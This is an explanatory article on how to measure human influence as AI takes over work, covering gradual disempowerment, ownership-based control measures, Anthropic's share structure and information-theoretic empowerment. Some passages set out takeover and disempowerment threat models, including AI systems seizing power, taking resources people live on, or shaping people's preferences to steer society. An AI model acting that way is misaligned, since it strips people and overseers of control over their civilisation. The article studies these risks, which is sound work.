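# Measuring human influence: individuals, institutions and humanity as a whole

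## What measuring human influence involves

Measuring human influence means estimating how far people determine what happens in their economies, governments and cultures. It has become more urgent because AI systems now do work and make decisions that people used to handle. Some researchers argue that people could lose control of their societies through this handover, even if no AI system seizes power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this process gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. By October 2026 the idea had reached mainstream news, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Anyone who claims that human influence is falling needs to specify the unit of analysis, meaning whose influence is being measured. It may be a person, an institution that people run, or humanity as a whole.

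### A firm that automates

A hypothetical home insurer has 2,000 employees and a fifth of its market. Over three years, it hands pricing, claims and customer service to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Its costs fall, two rivals leave the market, and its market share rises to half. The 300 remaining employees monitor the agents and can overrule their decisions, but seldom do. Whether human influence has risen or fallen depends on whether one measures the influence of individuals, institutions or humanity as a whole.

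| Whose influence | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's, over its market | Up | Customers and repair companies have fewer alternatives to it |
| The employees', over what the firm does | Down | Agents settle the cases that staff used to settle |
| The customers', over their own terms | Down | Threatening to switch insurer carries less weight |
| The owners', over the firm | Up or down | It depends on who sets the agents' goals and who can check their work |
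| Humanity's | Unclear | It depends on whether any person still directs what the firm does |

The change in the owners' influence is the hardest to judge. If the board used to set targets that five layers of managers diluted, and the agents now carry them out exactly, the owners decide more than before. If the agents also compile the figures and draft the options, and the board approves plans it cannot check, the owners grow richer but decide less. The company's accounts could look the same in both cases. A researcher who treats the firm as a human institution and tracks its market share would correctly record a gain in human influence, while a colleague who surveys the employees would correctly record a loss.

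Parts of this story resemble recent events at Block, a payments company that cut its staff by 40 per cent in early 2026. Weeks later, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted the end of middle management (Munis, 2026). In Sequoia Capital's *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and the investor Roelof Botha explain that they want AI to do the coordination that companies have relied on a human hierarchy to do. It is unclear who inside the firm would gain. Dorsey maintains in Sequoia Capital's *Jack Dorsey* that anyone at the company, not only its chief executive, could query the resulting model of the business and come away with the same understanding. But having access to information is far less than having a say in decisions, and the plan came from the company's leadership. Dorsey is Block's chairman and co-founder, Payments Dive notes, and Botha is its lead independent director and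 a partner at Sequoia, which invested in Block years ago. Their essay describes what two people with a stake in the company intend to do, and it doesn't show whether Block's power over its market has grown.

Evidence from a wider set of firms is suggestive at best. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) drew on more than twenty companies in four industry groups. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that in the AI applications examined, workers supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less, with no consistent change in the skills required. This finding describes workers' duties but doesn't establish how much influence they have, since a supervisor who can halt a process may decide more than the operator did or may merely watch it run.

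### Influence, power and luck

Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that one has to settle what disempowerment means before asking whether AI will bring it about. Influence is the capacity of a person or group to make outcomes differ according to what they want, and it draws on two older ideas about power. Power-to is the capacity to bring things about, which Bales describes as the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Power-over is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. For example, an insurer gains power-to when it becomes able to settle a claim in minutes, and power-over when it becomes able to get customers to sign terms they would once have refused.

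Philosophers disagree about how power-over and power-to relate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* cites Amy Allen and Steven Lukes for the view that power-over is a form of power-to, because imposing one's will on others is one particular capacity. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that these are two fundamentally different meanings of "power" and that it is a mistake to merge them in one theory. Someone building an index has to take a side, because a single scale could in principle cover both if Allen and Lukes are right, but on Pitkin and Wartenberg's view adding the two together produces a number with no clear meaning.

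Influence is also different from getting good outcomes. A passenger gets where she wants to go if her driver happens to be heading there, but she has influence over the trip only if the driver would have gone somewhere else had she wanted to.

The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished power from luck. As Timcke (2024) summarises in *A Social Analysis of Institutional Luck*, Barry saw power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one desires, and luck as a benefit that arrives without any exercise of power. Keith Dowding applied the idea to whole classes of people, arguing that capitalists are lucky because governments often do what they want without their having to intervene.

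Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, thinks that this classes too much as luck. He imagines a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. The godfather does nothing, yet every lesser mafioso who has to plead and bribe envies his power. Abizadeh sees the core of power as the capacity to obtain what one might want. He tests for it counterfactually, by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it.

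Someone whose AI assistant anticipates her wishes is in much the same position as the godfather. She can do nothing all day and keep her influence, so long as the assistant would act differently if her wishes changed. An index built on human activity (approvals given, hours worked, decisions signed) would wrongly record a loss of influence. However, Abizadeh's test alone is too broad for measuring influence. The sun would rise tomorrow if somebody favoured it, but nobody has influence over the sun. One also has to check that the outcome would change if the person wanted something else.

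Even these two checks take people's wants as given. Bales, following Lukes, points out that one way to exercise power over people is to shape what they prefer and believe. An AI system that did this on a large scale could steer a society even though its members got everything they asked for and passed both checks.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Most of the current interest in measuring humanity's influence goes back to Kulveit and colleagues. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

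1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve human interests tolerably well, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and more or less willing.
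3. As AI takes over the labour and the thinking, that need shrinks. Competition drives the change, since companies and governments that delegate well gain on those that hold back.
4. The explicit means then weaken too. Workers who lose income and bargaining power have less to spend and less to withhold, and a government that depends less on its citizens has less reason to heed them.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. Whoever holds economic power can use it to shape laws and culture, which in turn affect who holds economic power.
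6. People could thus end up unable to steer the systems they live under, perhaps for good, without a takeover or even a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Much of the argument depends on the claim that human participation is a large part of what has kept institutions responsive. This is hard to test, because no society has yet run without human labour. Pensioners are an obvious counterexample, but they cannot settle the question. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and governments court them. However, they live in states that still depend on everybody else's work, and many of them have savings and legal claims from years when their own work mattered. The dispute is about how well those protections would hold if almost nobody's labour mattered.

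This can happen without anyone acting foolishly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which takes a similar view to *Position*, describes humanity's loss of control as a gradual accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational. The insurer's board may have been right to automate, and so may every other board. An auditor who examined the decisions one at a time could approve each one and miss the trend, which is the main reason to measure influence at the level of a whole society.

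Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the means to secure what they need, however rich the economy has become. Suppose that people's combined income grows from 100 to 150 while the whole economy, including activity that AI systems run for their own ends, grows from 100 to 1,500. People can buy 50 per cent more than before, but their share of all spending has dropped from 100 per cent to 10. The rise in what they can buy matters more for goods that producers can make more of, such as bread or medicine. The drop in their share matters more for land or a legislature's attention, because there people have to outbid a rival with nine times their income.

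A measure of relative disempowerment needs a total amount of influence of which people hold a share, while a measure of absolute disempowerment needs a threshold below which people can no longer look after themselves. The two measures can give different results for decades. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who remain numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. An index of living standards would not detect that loss. The same paper represents human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves open how to assess it. It also sets a second condition for permanent disempowerment, which is that people must have lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. A single measurement cannot establish this, however low the result.

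Kulveit and colleagues present a scenario, not a measurement. EconoTimes notes that they give no probability or timetable, though they do propose indicators to watch, such as AI's share of economic output.

### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales distinguishes three of the ways people can lose power. He writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and sets aside slower routes. But his categories describe the condition people end up in, so they are just as useful for a gradual loss.

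Domination is being subject to illegitimate power-over. Plenty of power-over is harmless. Bales borrows Allen's example of a basketball coach who, with the players' consent and for their good, decides how they train and who plays where. This does not disempower them. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that the ability to control people illegitimately is already domination, even if it is never used. Bales leaves this question open and focuses on cases where someone does use it. Anyone designing a measure has to answer it, because counting only actual interference would record no domination under a master who could interfere at any time but has not yet done so.

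Incapacitation is a loss of power-to, particularly the power to build a flourishing life by getting food and shelter, forming relationships and doing things that seem worth doing. If AI systems took the resources that people live on, they would incapacitate those people without giving them orders or otherwise exercising power over them.

Bales defines disenfranchisement as humanity, as a species, losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Under this definition, any human influence counts against disenfranchisement, whether it comes from consulting everyone democratically or from the whims of one dictator.

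One person can be dominated or incapacitated while others are not. In the insurer's case, an employee might be dominated if software schedules and disciplines them with no way to appeal, and a dismissed claims handler might be incapacitated if they never find another livelihood. Neither can be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because the term describes humanity as a whole.

Two extreme cases show how much the influence of individuals can differ from that of humanity as a whole. In the first, one man rules the world through obedient AI systems. He dominates nearly everybody and may incapacitate millions, yet humanity is not disenfranchised, because a human still decides where civilisation goes. In the second, which comes from Bales, people keep Earth and flourish there, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which humans have no say. Humanity has lost its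 influence over most of what happens, even though no individual need be dominated or incapacitated. Bales concedes that some would not call this disempowerment, and he leaves the point partly open.

Measures of individuals can also miss a loss of collective influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, counts people as empowered if they see their situation accurately, sense what matters to them and act on it, even if the world around them remains at odds with their values. Everyone in a society could meet that standard while humans lost control of the society's direction.

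Anyone measuring human influence must make several decisions before collecting data. They must decide whether to study individuals, institutions or humanity as a whole, what to record about each person, and how to combine people if they want a total. They must also decide how much of an AI agent's work to credit to the person it acts for, and whether to look at an institution's power over the world or at who controls the institution from within. If influence has shifted, they need a way to tell whether it went from many people to a few or from people to AI systems. They also have to ask whether humanity's control comes in amounts.

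## Choosing whose influence to count

As the home insurer's case shows, the unit of analysis determines which changes a measure can detect. Each unit answers a different question.

| Unit | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Can this person still change what happens to them and around them? | Influence people have only when organised, such as a union's power to close a port |
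| Institutions | Which organisations shape a market, a law or a culture? | Who inside an organisation decides what it does |
| Humanity | Do people, taken together, still steer their civilisation? | How people divide that influence among themselves |
| People, state, enterprises and AI, as four actors | Is power moving from one bloc to another? | People who belong to several blocs, and people who direct the AI |

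### AI as a fourth actor

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose counting some AI systems as an actor in society alongside People, the State and Enterprises. Under their test, something is an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around its operations and treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Markets fail the test because they have no bounded organisation that produces identifiable decisions. The test is about function, so AI does not need a mind to pass it. Courts and regulators came to treat corporations as actors for practical reasons too.

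The scheme assigns other bodies to whichever actor funds them and holds them to account, so a state-funded laboratory may count as part of the State. Each actor can hold five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people take as fact), narrative (over how they interpret it), authoritative (resting on accepted legitimacy) and physical. The scheme also lists how each actor can check the others. For example, a legislature can ban an AI system, and workers can refuse to use it.

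The extra column is useful because, with only three actors, everything the home insurer's pricing agents do counts as enterprise power, even if nobody at the company directs them any more.

But whether an AI system passes the test depends on who is trying to override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe fraud-detection software at the UK Department for Work and Pensions that wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims. The software was an actor for claimants, who had no meaningful way to contest the result, but closer to a tool for the department, which paused parts of the system after public criticism. The article also describes AI's legitimacy as borrowed from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. That suggests the software is a delegate, in which case its power is already included in the State's column and a separate entry under AI counts it twice. The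 article's tables describe each actor's power in words, but anyone who wants numbers from the scheme needs a rule for dividing influence between an institution and its software.

### Whether an institution has influence of its own

A similar but much older problem than the one with AI arises between institutions and their members. Methodological individualism is the doctrine that researchers should explain social events through the actions and attitudes of individuals. The sociologist Max Weber, who defended it, held that states and companies are only the results of particular people's acts and the ways those acts are organised. On a strict version of this view, a firm's influence is whatever its owners, managers and staff exercise through it, so a researcher who has credited those people has nothing left to credit to the firm.

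The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, meaning that they form beliefs and goals and act on them fairly consistently. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members. But they add that a group's view on a question cannot always be inferred from its members' views on that question, partly because a group can reach a judgment that most of its members reject.

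They also have an account of how a group can control what its members do. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. One particular molecule cracks it, but the temperature made it nearly certain that some molecule would. Likewise, if one manager refuses to sign a dismissal, the firm's procedures may ensure that another does. Each signature is a person's act, but no signatory makes much difference to whether the employee is dismissed.

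One rough empirical check on whether influence belongs to an institution or the people running it is to see what happens when those people change. If a new chief executive reverses a firm's strategy within months, the influence probably lay with the office-holder. If five chief executives with different opinions all keep the strategy, it seems wrong to credit any of them with it. But the firm may not have had the influence either, because competitors might have bankrupted it under any other strategy, leaving the firm and its chief executives little choice.

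James Coleman, another sociologist, argued in *The Asymmetric Society* (1982) that organisations had gained power relative to human beings. He called companies, unions and government agencies "corporate actors" and contrasted them with natural persons. People increasingly deal with corporate actors, which usually have more resources and information and set most of the terms. A bank with a million customers is barely affected when one leaves, while that customer may struggle to replace the bank. Coleman had also argued in the 1970s that people who pool their resources in an organisation give up control over how it uses them, so people can lose power without any other person gaining it.

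Coleman counted corporate actors even though he was an individualist about explanation, so a researcher can do the same without accepting List and Pettit's philosophy. The dispute matters less for measurement than it may seem, because both sides agree that a firm acts only through people, and neither gives a reason to add the firm's influence to those people's as a separate quantity. They differ over what to do if a researcher credits every owner, manager and employee and some of the firm's influence is still unaccounted for. An individualist who rejects corporate actors will suspect that the researcher missed somebody, whereas Coleman would expect some influence to be left over.

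### Counting the same influence twice

Suppose one woman owns a company that sets the rent on 1,000 flats. A researcher who credits the company with 1,000 flats and the owner with 1,000 reports a total of 2,000, twice the number that exist. If the owner puts two holding companies between herself and the landlord company, the total rises to 4,000, although no tenant's rent has changed. Economic statisticians avoid a similar error when they measure national output. They don't add the full price of flour to the full price of bread, because the bread's price already includes the flour.

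The usual remedy is to trace control up through each company and credit only the ultimate holders, the people or bodies that nobody else controls. This requires distinguishing between owning a company's value and controlling the company. For example, A might hold 51 per cent of company B, whose only asset is 51 per cent of C, a company worth $1 billion.

- A's share of C's value is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 per cent, which comes to $260 million.
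- B's other shareholders have a claim on about 25 per cent of C, and C's own outside shareholders have the remaining 49 per cent.
- A's majority elects B's board. B's board votes B's majority in C, and so elects C's board.

A therefore controls all of C while owning 26 per cent of its value. If C in turn held 51 per cent of a company D, A would control D while owning 13 per cent of its value. A researcher who credits A with 26 per cent of C's influence understates A's power, and one who credits both A and B with all of it counts C's influence twice.

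### Who controls the world's large companies

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) made the best-known attempt to trace control worldwide, in *The network of global corporate control*. They define control roughly as the chance that a shareholder's interest prevails in a firm's business strategy, which comes close to influence over the firm. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database. They generally kept only the parent company of each business group to avoid listing the group several times, so the Coca-Cola Company stood for its Greek and Austrian bottlers too. They then followed ownership links up to shareholders and down to subsidiaries, which gave a network of 600,508 companies and shareholders with about a million ties.

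Their main analysis gives full control to any shareholder with more than 50 per cent and none to the others. They then add up what each shareholder controls directly and indirectly:

$$c_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,v_j + \sum_j C_{ij}\,c_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the revenue of firm $j$, $C_{ij}$ is the fraction of control that shareholder $i$ has over it, and $c_j$ is the revenue that firm $j$ controls through its own shareholdings. In the chain above, A's total is B's revenue plus C's, and B's total is C's revenue. These totals can be used to rank A and B, but adding them counts C's revenue twice.

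Loops of ownership cause a worse error. Suppose X owns all of Y, Y owns 99 per cent of X, and an outside investor owns the last 1 per cent of X. Each firm has revenue of 100. If control is proportional to shares, the formula gives X control over 19,900, because it counts the same revenue each time it goes round the loop. It gives the investor control over 200, the combined revenue of both firms, for a 1 per cent stake in X. Vitali and colleagues correct X's total by removing the links that lead back to X before they calculate it, which reduces it to 100. They correct the investor's total by counting only 1 per cent of the two firms' combined revenue, which is 2.

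The investor's 200 was correct as a measure of profits, since every dividend that leaves the loop goes to the only outsider. But it was badly wrong as a measure of control, because Y can outvote the investor at every meeting of X's shareholders. In practice the managers of the two firms could keep each other in office even if they owned no shares, leaving the investor with almost no control. This is one reason many legal systems restrict a subsidiary's right to vote its parent's shares.

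After these corrections, 737 top holders, or 0.61 per cent of all holders, had 80 per cent of the control over the corporations' revenue. Revenue itself was less concentrated, with the top 4.35 per cent of firms and shareholders accounting for 80 per cent of it. A group of 147 firms in a small, densely linked core had nearly 40 per cent of the control. The core's members together held about three-quarters of one another's ownership, and three-quarters of them were financial intermediaries.

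Vitali and colleagues found similar concentration under two other rules. One makes control proportional to ownership. The other squares each holder's share and divides the result by the sum of everyone's squares, which gives a large holder among many small ones most of the control. Agreement between the three rules is good evidence that a few holders dominated share ownership in 2007, but weaker evidence about who ran the companies.

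The physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam made this objection when the study appeared, saying that fund managers hold most shares and may not steer the firms they part-own. Vitali and colleagues answer that the top holders are at least able to exert considerable control, by voting or in private talks. That is a fair answer if influence means a capacity, whether or not it is used. But the core would need to coordinate to use its combined 40 per cent, and Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that no study shows whether it has ever acted as a bloc. The top holders are also mostly institutions. An index fund invests savers' money, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes, so whether the savers or the manager are counted as influential depends on whether the measure tracks money or votes.

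### Later measures

In their 2026 review of such methods, *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues criticise the use of a fixed threshold. A 50 per cent rule gives a 30 per cent shareholder no control, even if nobody else holds more than 1 per cent. It also misses intermediaries that pass control along a chain. La Porta and colleagues (1999) used lower cut-offs, such as 20 per cent, to trace ultimate owners, but these can give total control to a holder whom the others could outvote.

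The Network Power Index puts shareholders in a random order and adds up their votes until the total passes 50 per cent. It credits the shareholder whose votes tipped the total, then follows that shareholder's control through the network. It averages the results over many random orders. Abeltino and colleagues note that this still neglects intermediaries such as asset managers. Mizuno and colleagues designed a successor, Network Power Flow (2023), to credit intermediaries too.

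These choices can change the answer completely. The table applies simple versions of the rules to A's control of C in the chain above and to a shareholder who owns 30 per cent of a company when every other shareholder owns 1 per cent.

| Rule | A's control over C | The 30% holder's control |
|---|---|---|
| Control is proportional to ownership | 26% | 30% |
| A holder above 50% has full control | 100% | 0% |
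| A holder above 20% has full control | 100% | 100% |
| Squared share, relative to other holders | 96% | 93% |
| How often the holder tips a random order of votes | 100% | 42% |

The rules differ most in how they treat the 30 per cent shareholder, and large listed companies often have no majority owner. If a study applies only one rule to such companies, its results largely reflect that rule's assumption. In 2018 work reviewed by Abeltino and colleagues, Brancaccio and colleagues found that under 2 per cent of shareholders controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's listed capital. This fits the earlier finding but does little to answer Bar-Yam, since it also infers control from ownership.

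### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026 under a structure that none of these rules describes well. Its registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), describes two special shares with no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.

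*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects three. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two of those three and preferred investors elected the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Public shareholders own Class A shares, which give them a claim on profits and one vote per share. Together, these shares carry the remaining 49.9 per cent of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in the filing that these holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" before shareholders. The founders can outvote them except in two cases. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share also lapses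 once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days.

A measure based on ownership would rank shareholders' influence incorrectly. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares and equates 847 million shares with about 5 per cent of the company, which implies that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth. Amazon therefore owns more than all the founders combined but has far less formal control.

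Counting votes instead of shares gives the founders a majority, and a 50 per cent rule would then credit them with all the influence and the trust with none. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the founders' and the trust's powers as if they were percentages of the same vote. It is better to record each kind of decision separately: the trustees elect most of the board, and the founders decide the other seats and most shareholder resolutions. These entries do not cover day-to-day management, over which the trust has no authority, as Popular AI notes.

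Tracing the trust's power further is harder. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees run for a stated purpose and not for beneficiaries, so it has no owner. Existing trustees choose new ones. On paper, the trust's power therefore traces back to a few people, four at the time of the listing. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, the trustees control the board only as long as those two groups don't combine against them. The trust agreement was not public when loops wrote, shortly before the filing, so outsiders could not check its terms.

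Contracts are another source of influence that share registers don't record. Suppliers that own non-voting stock also have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

### Matching the unit to the decision

The decision a measure will inform should determine the unit measured, whether that is individuals, institutions or humanity as a whole. A workable rule is to choose the unit whose gain or loss of influence would change that decision. An analyst can test each unit by imagining a high result and then a low one. If the decision would be the same either way, that unit is the wrong one.

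In the home insurer's case, different public bodies therefore need to measure different units. A competition authority deciding whether to block the insurer's next acquisition needs to measure institutions, and should treat companies under common control as one. A labour ministry deciding whether staff need a right of appeal against scheduling software needs to measure individual people, because the insurer's growing market share has no bearing on whether an employee can challenge a shift. A securities regulator deciding what the insurer must tell investors needs the ultimate holders, listed separately for each kind of decision they control. A legislature deciding whether companies may operate with nobody able to redirect them needs to measure humanity as a whole. Its answer would change if the owners lost the ability to redirect the insurer, but not if power shifted from the staff to the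 owners.

Some decisions require measuring influence for two kinds of unit. A government that wants insurers to compete and their employees to keep a say has to track the influence of both firms and persons. It should not add the two figures together, because part of a firm's influence is also its employees' and would be counted twice. The four-actor scheme can help officials find a bloc that nobody can check, provided they don't add its columns together.

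Whoever commissions the measure should also choose the unit before collecting data, so that neither the insurer nor its employees' union can later pick the one that suits its case.

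## Measuring one person's effective choice

A person's influence depends on her effective choice, the range of goals she could attain given her knowledge, her resources and how others behave. Income and legal rights are easier to record, but two people with the same income and rights can often do very different things with them. The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach therefore distinguishes a person's resources from her capabilities, which are her real opportunities to do and be what she has reason to value. In his best-known example, a person who is fasting eats as little as a person who is starving, but could have chosen to eat.

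Sen uses the term "conversion factors" for the things that turn resources into capabilities. *Agency for Sustainable Development* (Patil and Rovenskaya, 2024) lists personal skills, health, public infrastructure and social norms among these factors. For example, a right to appeal against an insurer's refusal is little use to a customer who can't understand the refusal letter.

Sen also separates the opportunities people have from the process by which they choose. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) illustrates this with Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. If her society bars women from civil engineering, she has lost an opportunity. If an official picks teaching for her, the process is at fault even if she would have picked it herself. Most formal measures deal with opportunity, while some surveys are designed to measure the process.

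### Ranking sets of options

If capabilities are sets of options, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which of two sets offers more choice. In 1990 the economists Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three assumptions that look harmless:

- Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, since neither leaves anything to choose.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
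- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one they share, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The only consistent ranking that satisfies all three is a count of the options. With four options, a, b, c and d, the sets {a} and {c} rank equally, so adding b to both makes {a, b} rank equally with {c, b}. Likewise, {b} ranks equally with {d}, so adding c makes {b, c} rank equally with {d, c}. Every pair therefore ranks equally with every other pair, and the same step works for larger sets. Since {a, b} beats {a}, adding c to both means that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}, and in general one more option always means more freedom, whatever the option is.

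Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". If the home insurer sold the same policy under two brand names, a customer choosing between the brands would, by this measure, have as much freedom as one choosing between the insurer and a genuine rival. Counting would also mean that ten jobs a person would hate give her more freedom than two she would love.

Foster attributes the problem to the assumption that all single options are equal. When he relaxes the other two assumptions, so that an extra option need not add anything, the only rankings left still count options, up to some ceiling. He concludes that counting is defensible only if the researcher knows nothing about the options except how many there are. But researchers usually know more than that, because they have some information about what people prefer.

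Using preferences creates a different problem. If a set is worth as much as its best option, Jill's favourite career alone is worth as much as that career plus nine good alternatives. Foster instead considers several preferences that Jill might turn out to have, and counts one set as offering at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every one of them. An added option then increases freedom only if it beats the existing ones under some plausible preference, as a genuine rival would but a second brand name would not. Many pairs of sets can't be ranked this way, because each set is better under a different preference.

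Foster, citing the economist Walter Bossert, notes that Pattanaik and Xu also assume people get whatever they choose. Most real options give people only a chance of getting what they choose.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Computer scientists have a measure that handles chance and needs no preferences at all. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed treating the link between an agent's actions and what happens later as a communication channel, and measuring how much information it can carry:

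$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} \mathrm{MI}(A; S')$$

$A$ is the action and $S'$ is the later state. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is taken over every possible way of assigning probabilities to the actions. Eight buttons that reliably produce eight different results give 3 bits, because $2^3 = 8$, while eight that all do the same thing give 0. A two-way switch that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten gives about 0.53 bits.

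In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) compare empowerment to being glad to own a corkscrew with no particular bottle in mind. It measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it, and in principle applies equally to money in a bank account and sugar around a bacterium. In its original form, it also requires that the agent can sense the results, so it excludes influence that the person cannot sense.

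Empowerment's weakness is that it ignores whether anyone would want the results. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three turns. Under one setting of a machine, she can flip one of seven switches each turn or leave them alone. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits, but the switches are irrelevant to her goals and the machine blocks all four goals. Under another setting, the switches are frozen and she can attain whichever goal she likes, yet her empowerment is only 3.7 bits. An assistant built to maximise her empowerment would choose the first setting.

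Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that example to make the measures disagree, but the measures also disagree in ordinary cases. They also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome counted as a goal, which should favour agreement. Empowerment and a measure of goal attainment still ranked only about four in five pairs of situations in the same order.

### Goal attainment and individual power

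Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, bring goals back in. They are designing an objective for AI systems that would protect human power, which requires measuring that power one person at a time. They treat a goal as a set of states of the world in which the person has what she wants. For each goal $g$ and current state $s$, they define her goal-attainment capability:

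$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s\\ 0 & \text{if events have ended without } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C(s',g)] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is taken over the states $s'$ that might come next if she pursued $g$ and everyone else behaved as predicted. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of goals that take longer. $C$ is therefore a discounted probability of success.

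Suppose a customer wants her insurer to reverse a refused claim. She has an 80 per cent chance of working out how to appeal, and a reviewer then has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing with her. If each stage takes one period and $\gamma$ is 0.9, her capability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.32. Better knowledge would raise the 0.8 and a more receptive reviewer would raise the 0.5, so either would increase her capability without changing her legal right to appeal.

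This formula is based on six axioms. Capability must depend only on how probable the different courses of events are. It must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach and 1 only when the goal already holds. Today's capability must depend only on the range of capabilities she might have at the next step, and must rise continuously as those rise. Finally, if two prospects share a possible next state, that state can't affect which prospect is better. This last condition, which is similar to one in expected-utility theory, leads to an average over next states. The axioms still allow a family of formulas, since one could transform the capabilities before and after averaging. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest, and acknowledge that they do so for pragmatic reasons.

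They then combine a person's capabilities across all her possible goals into her individual power, in bits:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C(s,g)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta>1$$

This form follows more tightly from its axioms.

| Axiom | What it requires | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only how attainable the goals are matters, whatever they are | Every goal gets the same treatment |
| Continuity and increase | Power rises smoothly when any goal becomes more attainable | No jumps or ignored goals |
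| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher | Power depends on a sum over goals |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal with no chance of success changes nothing | Such goals add zero to the sum |
| Reliability | Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each goal's term curves upwards |
| Delay | Scaling all capabilities by the same factor leaves rankings unchanged | Each term is a power, $C^\zeta$, with $\zeta$ above 1 |
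| Composition | Power over two unconnected parts of life adds up | The logarithm |

Under the composition axiom, for example, a person who can secure any of four meals and any of eight films can secure 32 combinations. Multiplying the options corresponds to adding the bits. The meals give 2 bits and the films give 3, for a total of 5 bits, and $2^5 = 32$.

The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. With $\zeta = 2$, four goals that a person can attain with certainty give $\log_2(4 \times 1^2) = 2$ bits, while eight goals that she can each attain with probability one half give $\log_2(8 \times 0.25) = 1$ bit. A different exponent would change the second result but not the first.

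| Situation | $\zeta = 1$ | $\zeta = 2$ | $\zeta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 goals, each certain | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 goals, each with probability 1/2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1,000 goals, each with probability 1/100 | 3.3 bits | −3.3 bits | −10 bits |

The reliability axiom rules out $\zeta = 1$, which the table includes only as the limiting case. The table's figures leave out delay and a feature of the full model that prevents negative totals, namely that a person's present situation always satisfies at least one goal.

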